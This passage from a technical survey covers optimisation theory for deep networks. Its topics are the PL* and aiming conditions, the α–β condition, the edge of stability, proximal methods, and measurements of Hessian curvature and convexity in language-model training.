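Deep networks behave similarly because their predictions become nearly linear in the parameters as the width grows. Liu and colleagues use an earlier result about networks with H hidden layers, a linear output and Gaussian starting weights. Within distance R of the start, the Hessian of each prediction has norm of order R^(3H)/√m, up to logarithms, where m is the width of the narrowest hidden layer. If this norm is at most h, each row of J changes by at most hR, and the kernel changes by at most 2G√n hR. So if the network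 is wide enough, λ_min stays close to its initial value λ₀. For wide networks, λ₀ is positive with high probability unless the training data are degenerate.

The kernel only has to be bounded away from zero, so it need not be nearly constant. If the network applies a final nonlinear function to its output, the kernel can change a lot even at large widths. PL* still holds, with its constant multiplied by ρ², if the slope of that function is at least some ρ > 0 on the outputs that occur. Liu and colleagues also extend the result to convolutional and residual networks. Their proof requires activation functions with second derivatives, which excludes ReLU, although they believe the result also holds for ReLU.

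### The price of the guarantee

The sufficient width is enormous. For a linear output, it is of order

nR^(6H + 2)/(λ₀ − μ)²,

again up to logarithms. With two hidden layers, doubling the radius multiplies it by 2¹⁴, or about 16,000. Other proofs need less. Islamov, Ajroldi and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Characterization of Neural Networks without Over-Parametrziation*, report that the weakest requirement they know of grows like n^1.5. For the 60,000 images of handwritten digits in the MNIST training set, that would be about 15 million neurons in a layer, ignoring constants. With 784 pixels per image, the first layer alone would have over 11 billion weights.

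A network whose kernel stays constant also trains almost like a linear model whose fixed features are the network's gradients at its random starting point. The guarantee therefore resembles the one for training on frozen features. A network that learns substantially different features during training is outside this regime.

PL* also forces an exact fit, whereas large language models finish training with a loss well above zero. Liu and colleagues therefore propose a relaxed version that requires the inequality only where the loss is at least ε. Gradient descent then brings the loss below ε in a number of steps of order log(1/ε), whatever the shape of the landscape below that level. They conjecture that many large models satisfy this relaxed condition until training stops, but they don't prove it for any particular network.

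Limiting the training data can remove the need for great width. Sourav Chatterjee, who introduced the condition 2f(θ₀) < μr², constructed feedforward networks of finite width and depth that satisfy it. These networks have smooth, strictly increasing activation functions and at least as many input coordinates as training examples, so a training set of 784-pixel images can contain at most 784 images.

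An and Lu (2023), in *Convergence of stochastic gradient descent under a local Łojasiewicz condition*, extend Chatterjee's result to stochastic gradient descent (SGD), where one unlucky step can carry the parameters out of the ball. They assume that the typical size of the noise is at most proportional to the square root of the loss, so the noise shrinks as the loss approaches zero. They also assume that the loss stays above some positive level near the edge of the ball. For any δ > 0, if the initial loss is low enough, SGD then stays in the ball with probability at least 1 − δ, and in that case the loss converges linearly to zero. They also show that convergence can fail if the noise is merely bounded, even with decreasing step sizes.

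### The student–teacher counterexample

Safran and colleagues proved that the PL inequality fails near the minimisers of a student network with one more neuron than its teacher. This doesn't contradict Liu and colleagues' result for wide networks, because the two papers define over-parameterisation differently. Liu and colleagues compare parameters with training examples, while Safran and colleagues compare student neurons with teacher neurons. In Safran and colleagues' setting, the loss averages over all Gaussian inputs, which amounts to infinitely many examples, so no finite network is over-parameterised in Liu and colleagues' sense.

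The kernel guarantee weakens steadily as the number of examples n grows toward this limit. If the gradient of each prediction has length at most G₁, the n eigenvalues of the kernel add up to at most nG₁², so the smallest is at most G₁². Averaging the loss over examples instead of summing it divides the constant by n, so the guaranteed μ for the average loss is at most G₁²/n, which goes to zero as n grows. The guaranteed μ is already exactly zero once the examples outnumber the parameters.

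The PL inequality can hold even where the kernel is singular. Liu and colleagues prove that if the kernel is singular at some point, the inequality fails there for *some* choice of labels. In the student–teacher problem, the labels come from a network that the student can copy exactly. When the two networks have the same number of neurons, the loss is strongly convex near its minimisers and so satisfies the PL inequality there, even though any finite network's kernel is singular on infinitely many examples.

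The wide-network theory also cannot easily explain why a few extra neurons make training easier. Safran and colleagues cite an earlier result that the theory cannot account for learning even a single ReLU neuron unless the number of student neurons is exponential in the input dimension.

### The aiming condition

The PL inequality limits how small the gradient can be but not where it points, which matters for SGD. When the model can fit every example exactly, SGD converges linearly under the PL inequality, but the known guarantees require small steps. If the individual losses are about as smooth as their average, the number of steps these guarantees require grows like κ², compared with κ for gradient descent.

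Liu, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues (2023), in *Aiming towards the minimizers*, close this gap with a condition on direction. With θₚ the minimiser nearest to θ and a lowest loss of zero, the aiming condition with constant c > 0 is

⟨∇f(θ), θ − θₚ⟩ ≥ c f(θ).

A convex loss satisfies it with c = 1 and a quadratic one with c = 2. The proof for SGD takes one step of algebra. Write D for the distance from θ to θₚ. After a step on a random example i, the expected squared distance to θₚ is

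D² − 2η⟨∇f(θ), θ − θₚ⟩ + η² · (average of ‖∇fᵢ(θ)‖²).

Each fᵢ is non-negative and L-smooth, so ‖∇fᵢ‖² is at most 2Lfᵢ. Together with the aiming condition, this bounds the expression by D² − 2η(c − ηL)f(θ). Quadratic growth makes f(θ) at least (μ/2)D², so with η = c/(2L) each step multiplies the expected squared distance by at most

1 − c²/(4κ).

The number of steps is of order κ log(1/ε), as for gradient descent. For κ = 1,000, the number of steps in the earlier guarantees is a thousand times as large.

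If the Hessian changes at a limited rate and the loss grows quadratically, the aiming condition holds near the set of minimisers with c arbitrarily close to 2. It therefore holds near (1, 1) in the two-weight network, even though the loss is not convex there. It is harder to show that training starts close enough to the minimisers. The 2023 paper proves this for very wide networks with a linear output, where c = 1 and the required width has the same form as for PL*. For SGD to fail with probability at most δ, the radius of the ball must also grow in proportion to 1/δ. The required width depends on a high power of the radius, so a narrower network suffices if we accept a moderate δ, run SGD several times and keep a run with low loss.

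The experiments support the theorem's conclusion more than its assumption. On MNIST, a network with three hidden layers of 1,000 neurons reduced its loss at almost the same rate per step with small batches and with the full dataset, using a step size of 0.1 in both cases. This would be expected if aiming held, but the experiments did not measure the angle between the gradient and the direction to the nearest minimiser.

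Islamov and colleagues tried to measure aiming. They trained a three-layer LSTM, an older type of language model, on two text datasets and used the final parameters as a stand-in for the nearest minimiser. Early in training, the downhill direction pointed away from the final parameters. This is evidence against aiming, but it doesn't prove that aiming fails, because another minimiser may have been closer. In the same runs, the PL inequality could hold only with a constant of about 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷, which would make the guaranteed convergence extremely slow.

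### The α–β condition

Islamov and colleagues propose a condition that allows saddle points and bad local minima. For each example i, let fᵢ* be the lowest loss that any parameters achieve on that example alone. The α–β condition, with α > β > 0, is

⟨∇fᵢ(θ), θ − θₚ⟩ ≥ α(fᵢ(θ) − fᵢ(θₚ)) − β(fᵢ(θ) − fᵢ*) for every i.

Averaging over the examples makes it easier to interpret. Let Δ be f* minus the average of the fᵢ*, which is zero if one parameter vector is best for every example at once. The average of the inequalities is

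⟨∇f(θ), θ − θₚ⟩ ≥ (α − β)(f(θ) − f*) − βΔ.

This is the aiming condition with a tolerance of βΔ. At a stationary point the left-hand side is zero, so the excess loss there is at most βΔ/(α − β).

The guarantee for SGD has a similar limit. With step size η, the lowest expected excess loss in T steps is at most

D₀²/(η(α − β)T) + 2LηΔ/(α − β) + 2βΔ/(α − β),

where D₀ is the initial distance to the set of minimisers. More steps shrink the first term and smaller steps shrink the second, but the third remains.

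Islamov and colleagues prove that a two-layer ReLU network of any width, with logistic loss and weight decay, satisfies the condition on every bounded region that contains the minimisers. This sounds like a major advance over the wide-network theorems, but the condition is easy to satisfy. Setting α = β + 1 turns its right-hand side into

fᵢ(θ) − fᵢ(θₚ) − β(fᵢ(θₚ) − fᵢ*).

If no minimiser of the training loss is also optimal for a single example, the last bracket is positive. On a bounded region, a large enough β then makes the inequality hold for practically any smooth loss. But the error term 2βΔ grows with β, so the condition is more informative when it holds with a smaller β.

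A hypothetical language model with f* = 3 and every fᵢ* = 0 has Δ = 3. If the smallest workable pair were α = 1.1 and β = 1, the last term of the bound would be 60. A model that assigns equal probability to each of 50,000 possible tokens has a loss of only 10.8, so the theorem would not guarantee that training does better than uniform guessing.

The experiments cover many architectures, from small networks on clothing images to Pythia language models with 70 and 160 million parameters. Islamov and colleagues trained each configuration twice with the same random seed, using the final parameters of the first run in place of θₚ and checking the inequality at every step of the second. They found workable pairs with α ≥ β + 0.1 in every case, but this is weak evidence because a large β easily satisfies the condition. The trends are more useful. Deeper residual networks and larger batches allowed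 smaller values of α and β, while the smallest workable values rose and then fell as width increased. As Islamov and colleagues acknowledge, all the checks follow the paths of particular optimisers, so they don't establish the condition on the rest of the parameter space.

### Steps too large for the usual proofs

The guarantees so far require steps small enough for the loss to fall reliably. Gradient descent on networks often uses step sizes larger than 2 divided by the sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. With such step sizes, gradient descent would diverge on a quadratic loss, but on a network the loss can go up and down for a long time and still decrease overall.

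*Convergence Rates for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (MacDonald, Min and colleagues, 2025) proves convergence rates for this regime in a simple class of problems. The loss is ½(F(θ) − y)², with one example and one output. The minimisers, which fit the example exactly, form a curved surface, so the loss is not strongly convex. The paper instead assumes that the *sharpness* is strongly convex along paths that stay within this surface, where it forms a bowl around the flattest minimiser.

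They prove this for a product of any number of weights with a nonzero target, which includes the two-weight network. That network's minimisers form the curve ab = 1, on which the sharpness is a² + b² and equals the tangent kernel. The sharpness is lowest at (1, 1), where it equals 2 and its second derivative with respect to distance along the curve is 4.

Large steps make the parameters jump back and forth across the valley of minimisers. Because the valley walls are steeper where the sharpness is higher, each jump also pushes the parameters slightly along the valley towards flatter minimisers. This movement along the valley is approximately gradient descent on the sharpness, with a step size proportional to the square of the jump's length.

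In the two-weight network, the critical step size is 2 divided by the lowest sharpness, which is 1. For starts sufficiently close to the minimisers, there are three cases:

- Below 1, but too large for stability at the start, the jumps push the parameters towards flatter minimisers until the sharpness falls below 2/η. The loss then converges linearly to zero, before the parameters reach the flattest minimiser.
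- At exactly 1, the parameters approach (1, 1), but the distance shrinks only like 1/√t.
- Slightly above 1, they converge linearly to a permanent oscillation around (1, 1). With η = 1.05, both weights alternate between 1.091 and 0.873, and the loss alternates between 0.018 and 0.028.

Extending the proof to several examples or outputs would require analysing oscillations in several directions at once. The theorems also assume that the parameters start near the minimisers. MacDonald and colleagues conjecture that ordinary training brings them there.

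### What smoothness alone guarantees

Suppose we know only that the loss is L-smooth and bounded below. The first half of the proof about speed still applies, so each gradient descent step of size 1/L lowers the loss by at least ‖∇f(θₜ)‖²/(2L). The total decrease can't exceed f(θ₀) − f*. Adding up T steps gives

‖∇f(θ₀)‖² + … + ‖∇f(θ_(T−1))‖² ≤ 2L(f(θ₀) − f*).

The smallest of these T terms is at most their average, so some iterate has a gradient of norm at most ε once

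T ≥ 2L(f(θ₀) − f*)/ε².

For L = 1 and an initial excess loss of 1, reaching a gradient norm of 0.01 takes at most 20,000 steps, and reaching 0.001 takes at most two million. The number of parameters doesn't appear in the bound.

Noise makes this much slower. If the stochastic gradients are correct on average and have variance σ², each step of size η ≤ 1/L adds up to η²Lσ²/2 to the expected loss. The same summation then bounds the average expected squared gradient norm by

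2(f(θ₀) − f*)/(ηT) + ηLσ².

The best η is proportional to 1/√T, and the number of steps becomes

T = 8Lσ²(f(θ₀) − f*)/ε⁴.

With σ = 1 and the other values as before, a gradient of norm 0.01 now takes 800 million steps instead of 20,000.

Under strong convexity, a small gradient guarantees that the loss is nearly minimal and the parameters are close to the minimiser, but under smoothness alone it guarantees neither. At (0.001, 0.001), the gradient of the two-weight loss has norm 0.0014, but the loss is almost ½ and the nearest minimiser is 1.41 away. For networks in general, the gradient is also zero at the best constant prediction described in the previous section.

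Sometimes a small gradient guarantees that a quantity other than the loss is small. *Proxy Convexity* (Frei and Gu, 2022) replaces the excess loss in the PL inequality with a proxy g(θ) minus a fixed tolerance ξ. For a two-class neural network classifier with logistic loss, a suitable proxy is the average probability that the network assigns to the wrong label. That probability is at least ½ on every misclassified example, so the error rate is at most 2g(θ). If the gradient norm is at least a constant times g(θ) − ξ, the bound for stationary points implies that some iterate has g(θ) ≤ ξ + ε within order 1/ε² steps.

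Frei and Gu verify this for networks with one hidden layer of any width. Only the first layer is trained, and the activation function is smooth with a slope that never falls below a positive constant. For sufficiently regular data distributions, ξ is a constant times the square root of the best linear classifier's error rate. If that classifier misclassifies 1% of the data, the guarantee for the network is a constant times 10%.

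### Escaping saddle points

The origin of the two-weight loss is a saddle point. The Hessian at the origin has eigenvalue 1 along (1, −1), where the loss curves upward, and −1 along (1, 1), where it curves downward. Gradient descent from (1, −1) converges to the origin only because it starts exactly on the line b = −a. Any deviation from that line grows by a factor of 1 + η per step near the origin. If η = 0.1 and both weights start at 0.000001, they reach 0.1 after about 120 steps and arrive at (1, 1) soon afterward.

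A start chosen at random from a continuous distribution lies on the line with probability zero, but it may lie close enough to cause a long delay. Adding a small random push whenever the gradient is small makes the escape reliable. In 2017, Chi Jin and co-authors analyzed this method for functions whose Hessian changes by at most M times the distance moved. They proved that, with high probability, the method finds a point where the gradient has norm at most ε and no Hessian eigenvalue is below −√(Mε). The number of steps is still of order 1/ε², apart from logarithmic factors, and depends on the number of parameters only through those factors.

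This rules out saddle points with pronounced downward curvature, but not bad local minima or flatter saddle points. For example, with three weights, the loss ½(abc − 1)² has a Hessian of zero at the origin, so the origin passes the test although the loss there is ½. Gradient descent also escapes these flatter saddle points much more slowly. If all three weights start at 0.000001 and η = 0.1, it needs about ten million steps.

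### Making each subproblem strongly convex

Weight decay strong enough to outweigh all the downward curvature usually moves the minimiser far from that of the original loss. One can avoid this by centring the quadratic term on the current parameters and re-centring it after each step.

The method applies to weakly convex losses. A loss f is ω-weakly convex if f(θ) + (ω/2)‖θ‖² is convex. When f has continuous second derivatives, this means no Hessian eigenvalue is below −ω, so every L-smooth loss is L-weakly convex. A weakly convex loss can also have kinks like the one in |θ|, but not upward-pointing ones like the one in −|θ|.

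From the current point θ, choose ν > ω and minimise

f(φ) + (ν/2)‖φ − θ‖²

over φ. This proximal subproblem is strongly convex with constant ν − ω, so it has a unique minimiser θ̂. If f is L-smooth and ν = 2L, its Hessian eigenvalues lie between L and 3L. The condition number is then at most 3, and gradient descent solves the subproblem quickly.

At θ̂ the gradients of the two terms cancel, so

∇f(θ̂) = ν(θ − θ̂).

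If the solution is close to the current point, it is nearly stationary for the original loss. Unlike weight decay, the quadratic term is centred at the current point, so its gradient there is zero and it does not shift a stationary point.

Repeating the step with θ̂ as the new centre gives the proximal point method. Each step lowers f by at least (ν/2)‖θ − θ̂‖², and summing as before shows that reaching a gradient of norm at most ε takes at most 2ν(f(θ₀) − f*)/ε² subproblems. The logarithmic step count holds within each subproblem, but the bound on the number of subproblems still grows like 1/ε². The method also doesn't escape saddle points by itself. In the two-weight network with ν > 1, the origin is the only minimiser of the subproblem centred there, so the method stays at the origin if it starts there.

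### An example from language-model alignment

*Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models* (Li, Gaur and Aggarwal, 2026) uses these subproblems to analyse training on unreliable preference labels. In online alignment, a language model generates two responses to a prompt, a human or another model labels one as better, and the language model trains on the result. Li and colleagues assume that the probability of preferring the first response may differ from its true value by up to ρ in each comparison, and they minimise the loss under the worst such errors.

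The worst case has a simple form. For a given pair of responses, the expected loss is linear in the probability that the first one wins, so the worst error shifts this probability by the full ρ towards the label with the higher loss. The result is the ordinary loss plus

ρβR(θ),

where β is a fixed setting of the training method and R(θ) is the average absolute difference between the model's scores for the two responses. A score here measures how much more likely the model makes a response than it was before alignment.

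R is not convex, because changing θ changes which pairs the model generates. It would be convex for a fixed set of pairs. With one prompt and two possible responses, R is 0 at θ = 0, 0.393 at θ = 1 and 0.420 at θ = 2, but convexity would require the value at θ = 1 to be at most 0.210. The absolute value also gives the penalty kinks, so the theorem for smooth losses does not apply.

Li and colleagues prove that R is weakly convex if the parameters and the features of each response are bounded. If the ordinary loss is smooth, the whole objective is also weakly convex. They then run a projected stochastic subgradient method, which takes noisy downhill steps and moves the parameters back into the allowed region whenever they leave it. They use the proximal subproblem mainly to measure progress by ν‖θ − θ̂‖, which is small when θ is close to a nearly stationary point θ̂.

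This measure is needed because of the kinks in the loss. For the loss |θ|, the slope at θ = 0.001 is 1, the same as at any larger θ, even though the minimiser is only 0.001 away. With ν = 1, the solution of the subproblem is θ̂ = 0, and the measure is 0.001.

The paper's sample count is of order 1/ε², up to logarithms, where ε bounds the expected *square* of the measure. Bringing the measure itself down to ε takes order 1/ε⁴ samples, the same as the noisy rate for smooth losses. The guarantee applies to θ̂ rather than to the parameters that the algorithm returns. Solving one strongly convex subproblem at the end gives an approximation of θ̂, but this may take a lot of computation for a large model.

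The theorem covers only log-linear models, in which each response has a fixed feature vector and the logarithm of its probability is linear in the parameters, apart from a normalising term. A language model is log-linear if its features stay fixed during training, but not if training changes all its layers.

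## Measurements of curvature and convexity during training

Proofs about neural networks don't establish how much training reaches the badly behaved parts of the loss landscape, so researchers have measured curvature at the points training passes through. In language models, they find negative curvature throughout training, though its size depends on the setup. The loss often looks convex along the directions in which training moves, and convex theory predicts the shape of many loss curves well. But none of these measurements supports a strong convexity constant μ large enough to be useful.

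### How to estimate a spectrum

The Hessian of a model with 150 million parameters has more than 10¹⁶ entries, far too many to store. One can still multiply it by a vector v, because Hv is the gradient of the single number ⟨∇f(θ), v⟩ with v held fixed. This takes only a few times as much computation as an ordinary gradient.

The Lanczos algorithm uses these products to estimate the eigenvalues of H. It starts from a random vector, multiplies it by H, removes the parts of the result that lie along the earlier vectors, and repeats. The coefficients from m rounds form an m × m matrix whose eigenvalues approximate those of H. Each approximate eigenvalue has a weight that estimates how many eigenvalues of H lie near it. The estimates of the largest positive and negative eigenvalues become accurate first, and those of eigenvalues near zero last.

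Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, ran 1,200 rounds on a language model with 150 million parameters. Rounding errors spoil the results after about 100 rounds unless all the earlier vectors are kept, so they stored them, using 750 gigabytes across 16 processors. By their rule of thumb, m rounds resolve eigenvalues down to 1/m² of the largest, which for 1,200 rounds is about one part in 1.4 million.

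No current method can measure a small μ in a large model. A loss with a condition number of ten million would look the same as one with flat directions. Showing that a loss is not convex is much easier, because one clearly negative Hessian eigenvalue is enough.

Small batches exaggerate negative curvature, as Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* Suppose the loss on one batch has curvatures 3 and −1 along two directions, and the loss on another has −1 and 3. Each has a smallest eigenvalue of −1, but their average has curvature 1 in both directions and is strongly convex. Meterez and colleagues computed each product over 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and found no significant difference when they used 100 million.

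### From small networks to language models

In 2016 and 2017, Levent Sagun and co-authors computed the eigenvalues of the loss Hessian for networks small enough to do so exactly. Most eigenvalues were close to zero, a few were much larger, and some were negative but small in magnitude compared with the largest positive ones. Later studies used the Lanczos algorithm to estimate the eigenvalues for larger image classifiers and found about as many large outliers as classes. Several also found that the Hessian of an untrained network has many large negative eigenvalues, which move quickly toward zero once training begins.

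Cai and colleagues extended these measurements to more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 training runs of language models with 43 to 787 million parameters. The smallest eigenvalue was consistently negative. After the warm-up phase, in which the learning rate rises from zero, its absolute value was at most a tenth of the largest positive eigenvalue.

AdamW divides each update by past gradient sizes, which amounts to rescaling the parameters, and these eigenvalues measure the curvature after that rescaling. Rescaling changes the size of the eigenvalues but not how many are negative, so the loss itself was nonconvex at these checkpoints. The measured curvature also included the weight decay of 0.1, which was too weak to cancel the negative curvature.

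Negative curvature is not always small, however. Meterez and colleagues also rescaled by Adam's step sizes, and their negative eigenvalues were as large in magnitude as the positive ones with batches of 64 sequences, and significantly larger with batches of 1,024. The corresponding directions lay almost entirely in one type of layer. The suspected cause is neurons that almost never activate. Their gradients are nearly always zero, so Adam divides by a number close to zero and inflates whatever curvature they have. Unlike Cai and colleagues, Meterez and colleagues used no weight decay, and they averaged squared gradients by a different rule, so the two results need not contradict each other. However, the ratio of one tenth may depend on the training recipe.

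*Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) reports extremely large negative eigenvalues for the largest model measured so far, an open-weight OpenAI model with 120 billion parameters. The estimate used only 10 Lanczos rounds, and the model's training data are unknown, so the measured loss may not be the one that training minimised. The paper calls its plot of the results only indicative.

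Meterez and colleagues find that, near zero, the i-th largest eigenvalue falls roughly as a power of i over the part of the tail they can resolve. The exponent is about −0.65 for the full Hessian and about −0.96 for the Gauss–Newton matrix, which is the first of the two terms in the chain-rule formula for the Hessian and never contributes negative curvature. The exponents barely depend on the batch size or on Adam's rescaling. No visible gap separates the small eigenvalues from zero, so the spectrum gives no natural candidate for the strong convexity constant μ.

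### The edge of stability

On a quadratic loss, gradient descent diverges if the step size exceeds 2 divided by the sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. The textbook advice is therefore to find the smoothness constant L, then choose a step size below 2/L, usually 1/L.

In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and co-authors trained neural networks using full-batch gradient descent with a fixed step size η. The sharpness typically rose until it was close to 2/η, then hovered there. That level is 200 for η = 0.01 and 400 for η = 0.005. The loss went up and down from step to step but kept falling over longer periods. They called this regime the edge of stability.

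The curvature that training meets thus depends on the step size. Someone who measures L, halves the step for safety and carries on may soon find that L has doubled. The standard guarantee also becomes empty. For an L-smooth loss, a step of size η lowers the loss by at least

η(1 − ηL/2)‖∇f‖².

The guaranteed decrease in the loss from one gradient step is ‖∇f‖²/(2L) at η = 1/L, as in the proof about speed, but zero at η = 2/L. Training can still make progress at that step size because jumping across the valley moves the parameters towards flatter regions, as in the two-weight network.

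*A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) finds that sharpness rises only if it would settle above its starting value and the effective learning rate allows the increase.

In *Empirical Tests of Optimization Assumptions in Deep Learning*, Tran, Zhang and Cutkosky (2024) followed sharpness in large models with less computation by dividing the change in the gradient between two consecutive steps by the distance moved. This ratio closely tracked the largest eigenvalue on small networks. In larger networks it often reached values between a thousand and a million, and it rose whenever the schedule lowered the learning rate, as expected at the edge of stability.

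They also checked whether steps overshoot. On a quadratic with curvature c, a step of size η multiplies the gradient by 1 − ηc. If ηc is above 1, the step passes the minimum, and the new gradient points in the direction of the step, so going further that way would raise the loss. This never happens with the textbook step of 1/L. In nearly all their deep learning experiments, the inner product of the new gradient with the step just taken was positive on average, which suggests that the parameters were bouncing between the walls of a narrow valley. The exception was GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, on a text collection called the Pile, but there too the average became positive when they shuffled the data.

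With small batches, the limit on the step size depends on noise as well as sharpness. Take one parameter and two equally common examples, one with curvature 0 and one with curvature 2. The average curvature is 1, so full-batch gradient descent is stable up to η = 2. Stochastic gradient descent multiplies the expected squared distance by

½ · 1 + ½(1 − 2η)²

per step, which stays at or below 1 only up to η = 1.

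Cai and colleagues tested language models by replacing the loss at a checkpoint with its quadratic approximation and simulating training on it at different learning rates. Negative curvature makes such an approximation diverge at any learning rate, so they first added just enough of a quadratic term to cancel it. In one example, the simulation stayed bounded at 0.8 and 1.0 times the actual learning rate and diverged at 1.2 times. Most runs were similarly close to the divergence threshold for much of training, but they moved away from it when the learning rate had decayed far enough or when the batch size was small.

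Meterez and colleagues dispute the exception for small batches. They argue that the other study's simulations, which lasted at most 50 steps, covered very little data when each batch was small. Their own simulations ran for 10% of the training data and varied both the learning rate and the batch size. At batch sizes of 1 and 64, stability depended on the ratio of the two, which suggests that noise sets the limit, while at 1,024 it depended on the learning rate alone. Halving the learning rate always restored stability. The result depends on their removal of the 1% of sequences with the most extreme curvature; with those sequences included, nearly every setting diverged.

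### Curvature along the gradient

Milne measured curvature only in the direction of the gradient. If g is the gradient and H the Hessian, this curvature is gᵀHg/‖g‖², which takes two passes of backpropagation to compute. In the limit of tiny steps, it determines how quickly the gradient shrinks. If it never falls below c, the squared gradient norm after time t is at most e^(−2ct) times its initial value.

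The experiments covered image classification on MNIST (handwritten digits) and on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes). For each run, Milne found the moment after which the measured curvature stayed positive and computed how much of the total decrease in the loss came later.

| Dataset | Network | Share of the decrease | Curvature exceeded in 90% of measurements |
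|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LeNet-5 | 80% | 10.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet22 | 100% | 4.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet22 | 100%, after rounding | 5.9 |

The last column is an average over runs and covers only the period after that moment. Weight decay was at most 0.0005, which is too small to explain curvatures of this size. On CIFAR-100, only one of 20 runs had negative curvature along the gradient at any measured point.

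These numbers are almost no guide to μ, the least curvature in any direction. The curvature along the gradient is an average of the eigenvalues, weighted by the squared components of the gradient, and the largest components are usually in the directions of highest curvature. On the bowl ½(x² + 100y²), the gradient at (1, 1) is (1, 100), and the curvature along it is 99.99, although μ is 1. Replacing x² with −x² turns the bowl into a saddle whose least curvature is −1, but the curvature along the gradient at (1, 1) is still 99.99.

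The two-weight network ½(ab − 1)² shows that a whole training run can pass this test on a nonconvex loss. Start gradient descent at a = b = 1.2. By symmetry, both weights stay equal, and at a = b = t the Hessian has two eigenvalues:

- 3t² − 1 along the gradient, which falls from 3.32 to 2 as training converges to (1, 1);
- 1 − t² in the perpendicular direction, which starts at −0.44 and approaches zero from below.

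The curvature along the gradient is at least 2 for the entire run, but the loss is not convex at any point gradient descent visits before the end.

Milne also tested the theorem about piecewise strong convexity directly, on a network with two hidden neurons that learns the function x/4. On average, 87% of the decrease in the loss occurred in the region the theorem covers. But with the weight decay of 0.4 used here, the penalty on the weights outweighs any gain from fitting the data, so the best network has all its weights at zero.

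### The convexity ratio

Convexity also makes a claim about longer distances, which one can test without a Hessian. Tran and colleagues chose the quantity that the usual proof for stochastic gradient descent (SGD) needs. Let gₜ be the stochastic gradient at step t and θ* some reference point. Expanding the square gives

‖θₜ₊₁ − θ*‖² = ‖θₜ − θ*‖² − 2η⟨gₜ, θₜ − θ*⟩ + η²‖gₜ‖².

If D is the initial distance to θ* and the mean squared size of the gradients is at most G², then adding up T steps bounds the average inner product by

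D²/(2ηT) + ηG²/2

in expectation. So far the argument holds for any loss. Convexity enters only at the end, because it makes each inner product ⟨∇f(θₜ), θₜ − θ*⟩ at least as large as f(θₜ) − f(θ*). The bound then applies to the average excess loss as well, and the best step size, η = D/(G√T), gives DG/√T.

The convexity ratio measures how well that last step works over a whole run:

Σ⟨∇f(θₜ), θₜ − θ*⟩ / Σ(f(θₜ) − f(θ*)).

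For a convex loss it is at least 1. If it is a number K between 0 and 1, the proof still works, but the bound is 1/K times as large. If it is negative, the proof fails.

Tran and colleagues used the final parameters of an earlier training run as θ*. Their experiments included the image datasets CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which is much larger, and the language models BERT and GPT-2.

| Task | Convexity ratio |
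|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AdamW | above 1 |
| CIFAR-10, SGD with momentum | slightly below 1 at first, always above 0.5 |
| BERT, both optimisers | between 0.1 and 1 |
| GPT-2, both optimisers | negative |
| ImageNet | negative |

GPT-2 looked quite different when each point was compared with the one just before it. The average gap then had the sign that convexity requires, as it did for CIFAR-10. For BERT the sign alternated, and for ImageNet it was wrong throughout. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) likewise finds that the loss along the line between a pair of updates is almost always convex. A loss can thus look convex from one step to the next but not over the whole distance that training covers.

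A ratio above 1 would not establish strong convexity. The ratio is exactly 2 on any quadratic with a minimum at θ*, even one with a flat direction, which is not strongly convex. Strong convexity raises the lower bound on each inner product by (μ/2)‖θₜ − θ*‖², so a test for μ would also have to include the distances ‖θₜ − θ*‖, which the ratio omits.

A ratio below 1 is more informative, because the convexity inequality must hold between every pair of points. The results for BERT, GPT-2 and ImageNet therefore rule out convexity, whatever the reference point. Training may still have been moving towards a minimiser other than the reference point. In the two-weight network, for example, gradient descent from (0.5, 0.5) moves towards the minimiser (1, 1). The gradient at (0.5, 0.5) gives a ratio of 1.33 if the reference point is (1, 1), but −4 if it is the equally good minimiser (−1, −1).

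The first equation of this subsection suggests something similar may have happened with GPT-2. For plain SGD with a fixed step size, a negative sum of inner products means the parameters end up further from θ* than they started. The runs used momentum or AdamW, so this holds only loosely. A fairer test of whether the proof can be repaired would take the reference point from a repeat of the same run, as Islamov and colleagues did when they tested the α–β condition with a fixed random seed.

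### Convex theory as a forecasting tool

Researchers can also test the predictions of convex theory without checking its assumptions. *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling* (Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) compares a bound for SGD on convex losses with the loss curves of language models with 124 and 210 million parameters. This bound refines the one above by allowing any learning-rate schedule and by limiting the loss at the final step instead of the average over all steps.

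The analysis mainly covers two schedules. The cosine schedule lowers the learning rate along half a cosine wave. The warmup-stable-decay schedule keeps it constant for most of training and then lowers it linearly to zero. In practice, the loss under warmup-stable-decay drops suddenly when this cooldown starts. The bound, computed with D = G = 1 and no data, drops at the same point. The bound also matches practice in that the best learning rate is proportional to 1/√T and is about twice as large for the cosine schedule.

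The theory could explain the drop, because the bound for the final step contains an extra factor of about √(log T) when the learning rate is constant, and the cooldown removes it. The match depends on which bound is used, since an older bound on the best loss so far does not resemble real loss curves. The drop is also clearly visible only if the gradients do not shrink towards zero. This condition agrees with the measurements of Tran and colleagues, who found that gradient norms hardly fell for GPT-2 and even rose on ImageNet while the loss kept improving.

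Bu, Xu and Mao (2026), in *Convex Dominance in Deep Learning I*, turned the bound into a forecasting method. They treated D, G and the lowest loss as free constants, so D no longer needs to be the distance to a minimiser, nor G the size of a gradient. They fitted these constants to the first half of a training run and predicted the second half, for image models and GPT-2 and with several optimisers and schedules. The predictions reached an R² of at least 0.95, where 1 means a perfect match.

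Three free constants and a smoothly falling curve make a high R² fairly easy to reach. Extrapolation is a harder test. For runs of different lengths T, with a suitable schedule and a peak learning rate proportional to 1/√T, the method predicts

final loss = lowest loss + Q/√T,

where Q is another fitted constant. In 240 runs of between 100 and 500,000 steps, this formula extrapolated to runs about 80 times as long as those used for the fit. A learning rate tuned on a model with 100 million parameters also transferred to one with 7 billion. The formula becomes accurate only after about 2,500 steps, and when a model overfits badly it still predicts the training loss but not the test loss.

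In the fitted formula, the excess loss falls as 1/√T with training length T, which is the rate for losses that are merely convex. Training 100 times as long therefore cuts the excess loss by a factor of 10, compared with 100 at the strongly convex rate of 1/T.

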